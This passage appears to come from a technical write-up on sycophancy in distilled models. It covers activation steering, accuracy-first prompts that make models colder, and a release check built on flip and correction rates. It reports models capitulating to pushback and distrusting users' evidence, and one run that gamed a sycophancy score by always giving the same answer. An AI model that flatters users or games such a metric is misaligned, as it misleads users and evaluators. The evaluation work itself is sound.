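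Ideally, an intervention would stop a model from changing its answer only when its first answer is right. Lee tried this with Qwen3-4B. Whenever a classifier predicted that the first answer was correct, Lee added a direction to the model's activations to favor keeping that answer. A perfect classifier would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but the real one raised it by at most 0.4 because wrong answers weren't distinct enough from right ones in the model's activations.

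In advice and emotional conversations, the usual overcorrection is coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues saw this when they told models to put accuracy first. About half of the validation failures were severe, while 93% of the remaining sycophancy failures were mild. Even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth made two of four models colder. A teacher with such a prompt could pass its coldness to a student in every reply, since students copy tone easily. Prompting for both accuracy and warmth kept validation failures at or below their original level, but left sycophancy 5 to 18 points higher than the accuracy prompt did. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a general chatbot.

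### A release check

Before release, the developer should compare the student with the checkpoint it started from, using the same questions and allowing enough tokens to finish each reply. The developer has to report the flip rate and the correction rate together. Suppose the starting checkpoint answers 70% of questions correctly, and two training recipes each cut its flip rate from 20% to 8%.

| Model | Flip rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy after pushback |
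|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 20% | 40% | −2.0 points |
| Student A | 8% | 38% | +5.8 points |
| Student B | 8% | 12% | −2.0 points |

For student A, the last column is 0.30 × 38% − 0.70 × 8%. Student A capitulates less and still fixes its mistakes. Student B has the same flip rate, but it has mostly stopped changing its answers, and pushback lowers its accuracy as much as before.

An objection without evidence gives a model no new information, so the check also needs cases with evidence. The developer can follow a wrong answer with a short passage that supports the right one, presented once as a reference note and once as the user's own claim. Ma and colleagues found that all four of their models accepted the same evidence less often when it came from the user. If training widens that gap, the student has learned to distrust users rather than to evaluate their evidence. The developer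 should also follow some correct answers with irrelevant or misleading passages, because otherwise a model that accepts any reference note would get a perfect score.

An evaluation should also report accuracy without pushback. In one of Mytsyk and colleagues' runs, the model gave the same answer to every question. Because it never changed its answer, it had a perfect sycophancy score, but its accuracy had fallen to about 50%, which is chance on true-or-false questions.

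Only the questions a student answers wrong count toward its correction rate, so the test needs to be large. If a student answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, only 300 count, and at a correction rate of 40% the margin of error is about ±5.5 points. Reducing it to ±3 points takes about 3,400 questions in total.

The developer should decide in advance how large a drop in the student's correction rate to accept, say 5 percentage points. The student passes if its flip rate has clearly fallen and the 95% interval for the change in its correction rate rules out a larger drop. The same rule can apply to how often the student accepts evidence, agrees with users who are right, and praises work that deserves it. If the interval is too wide to decide, the test needs more questions. If the student fails because it corrects itself too rarely, more examples of mistaken users would probably make the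 problem worse, so the next training set should contain more users who are right and can show why.
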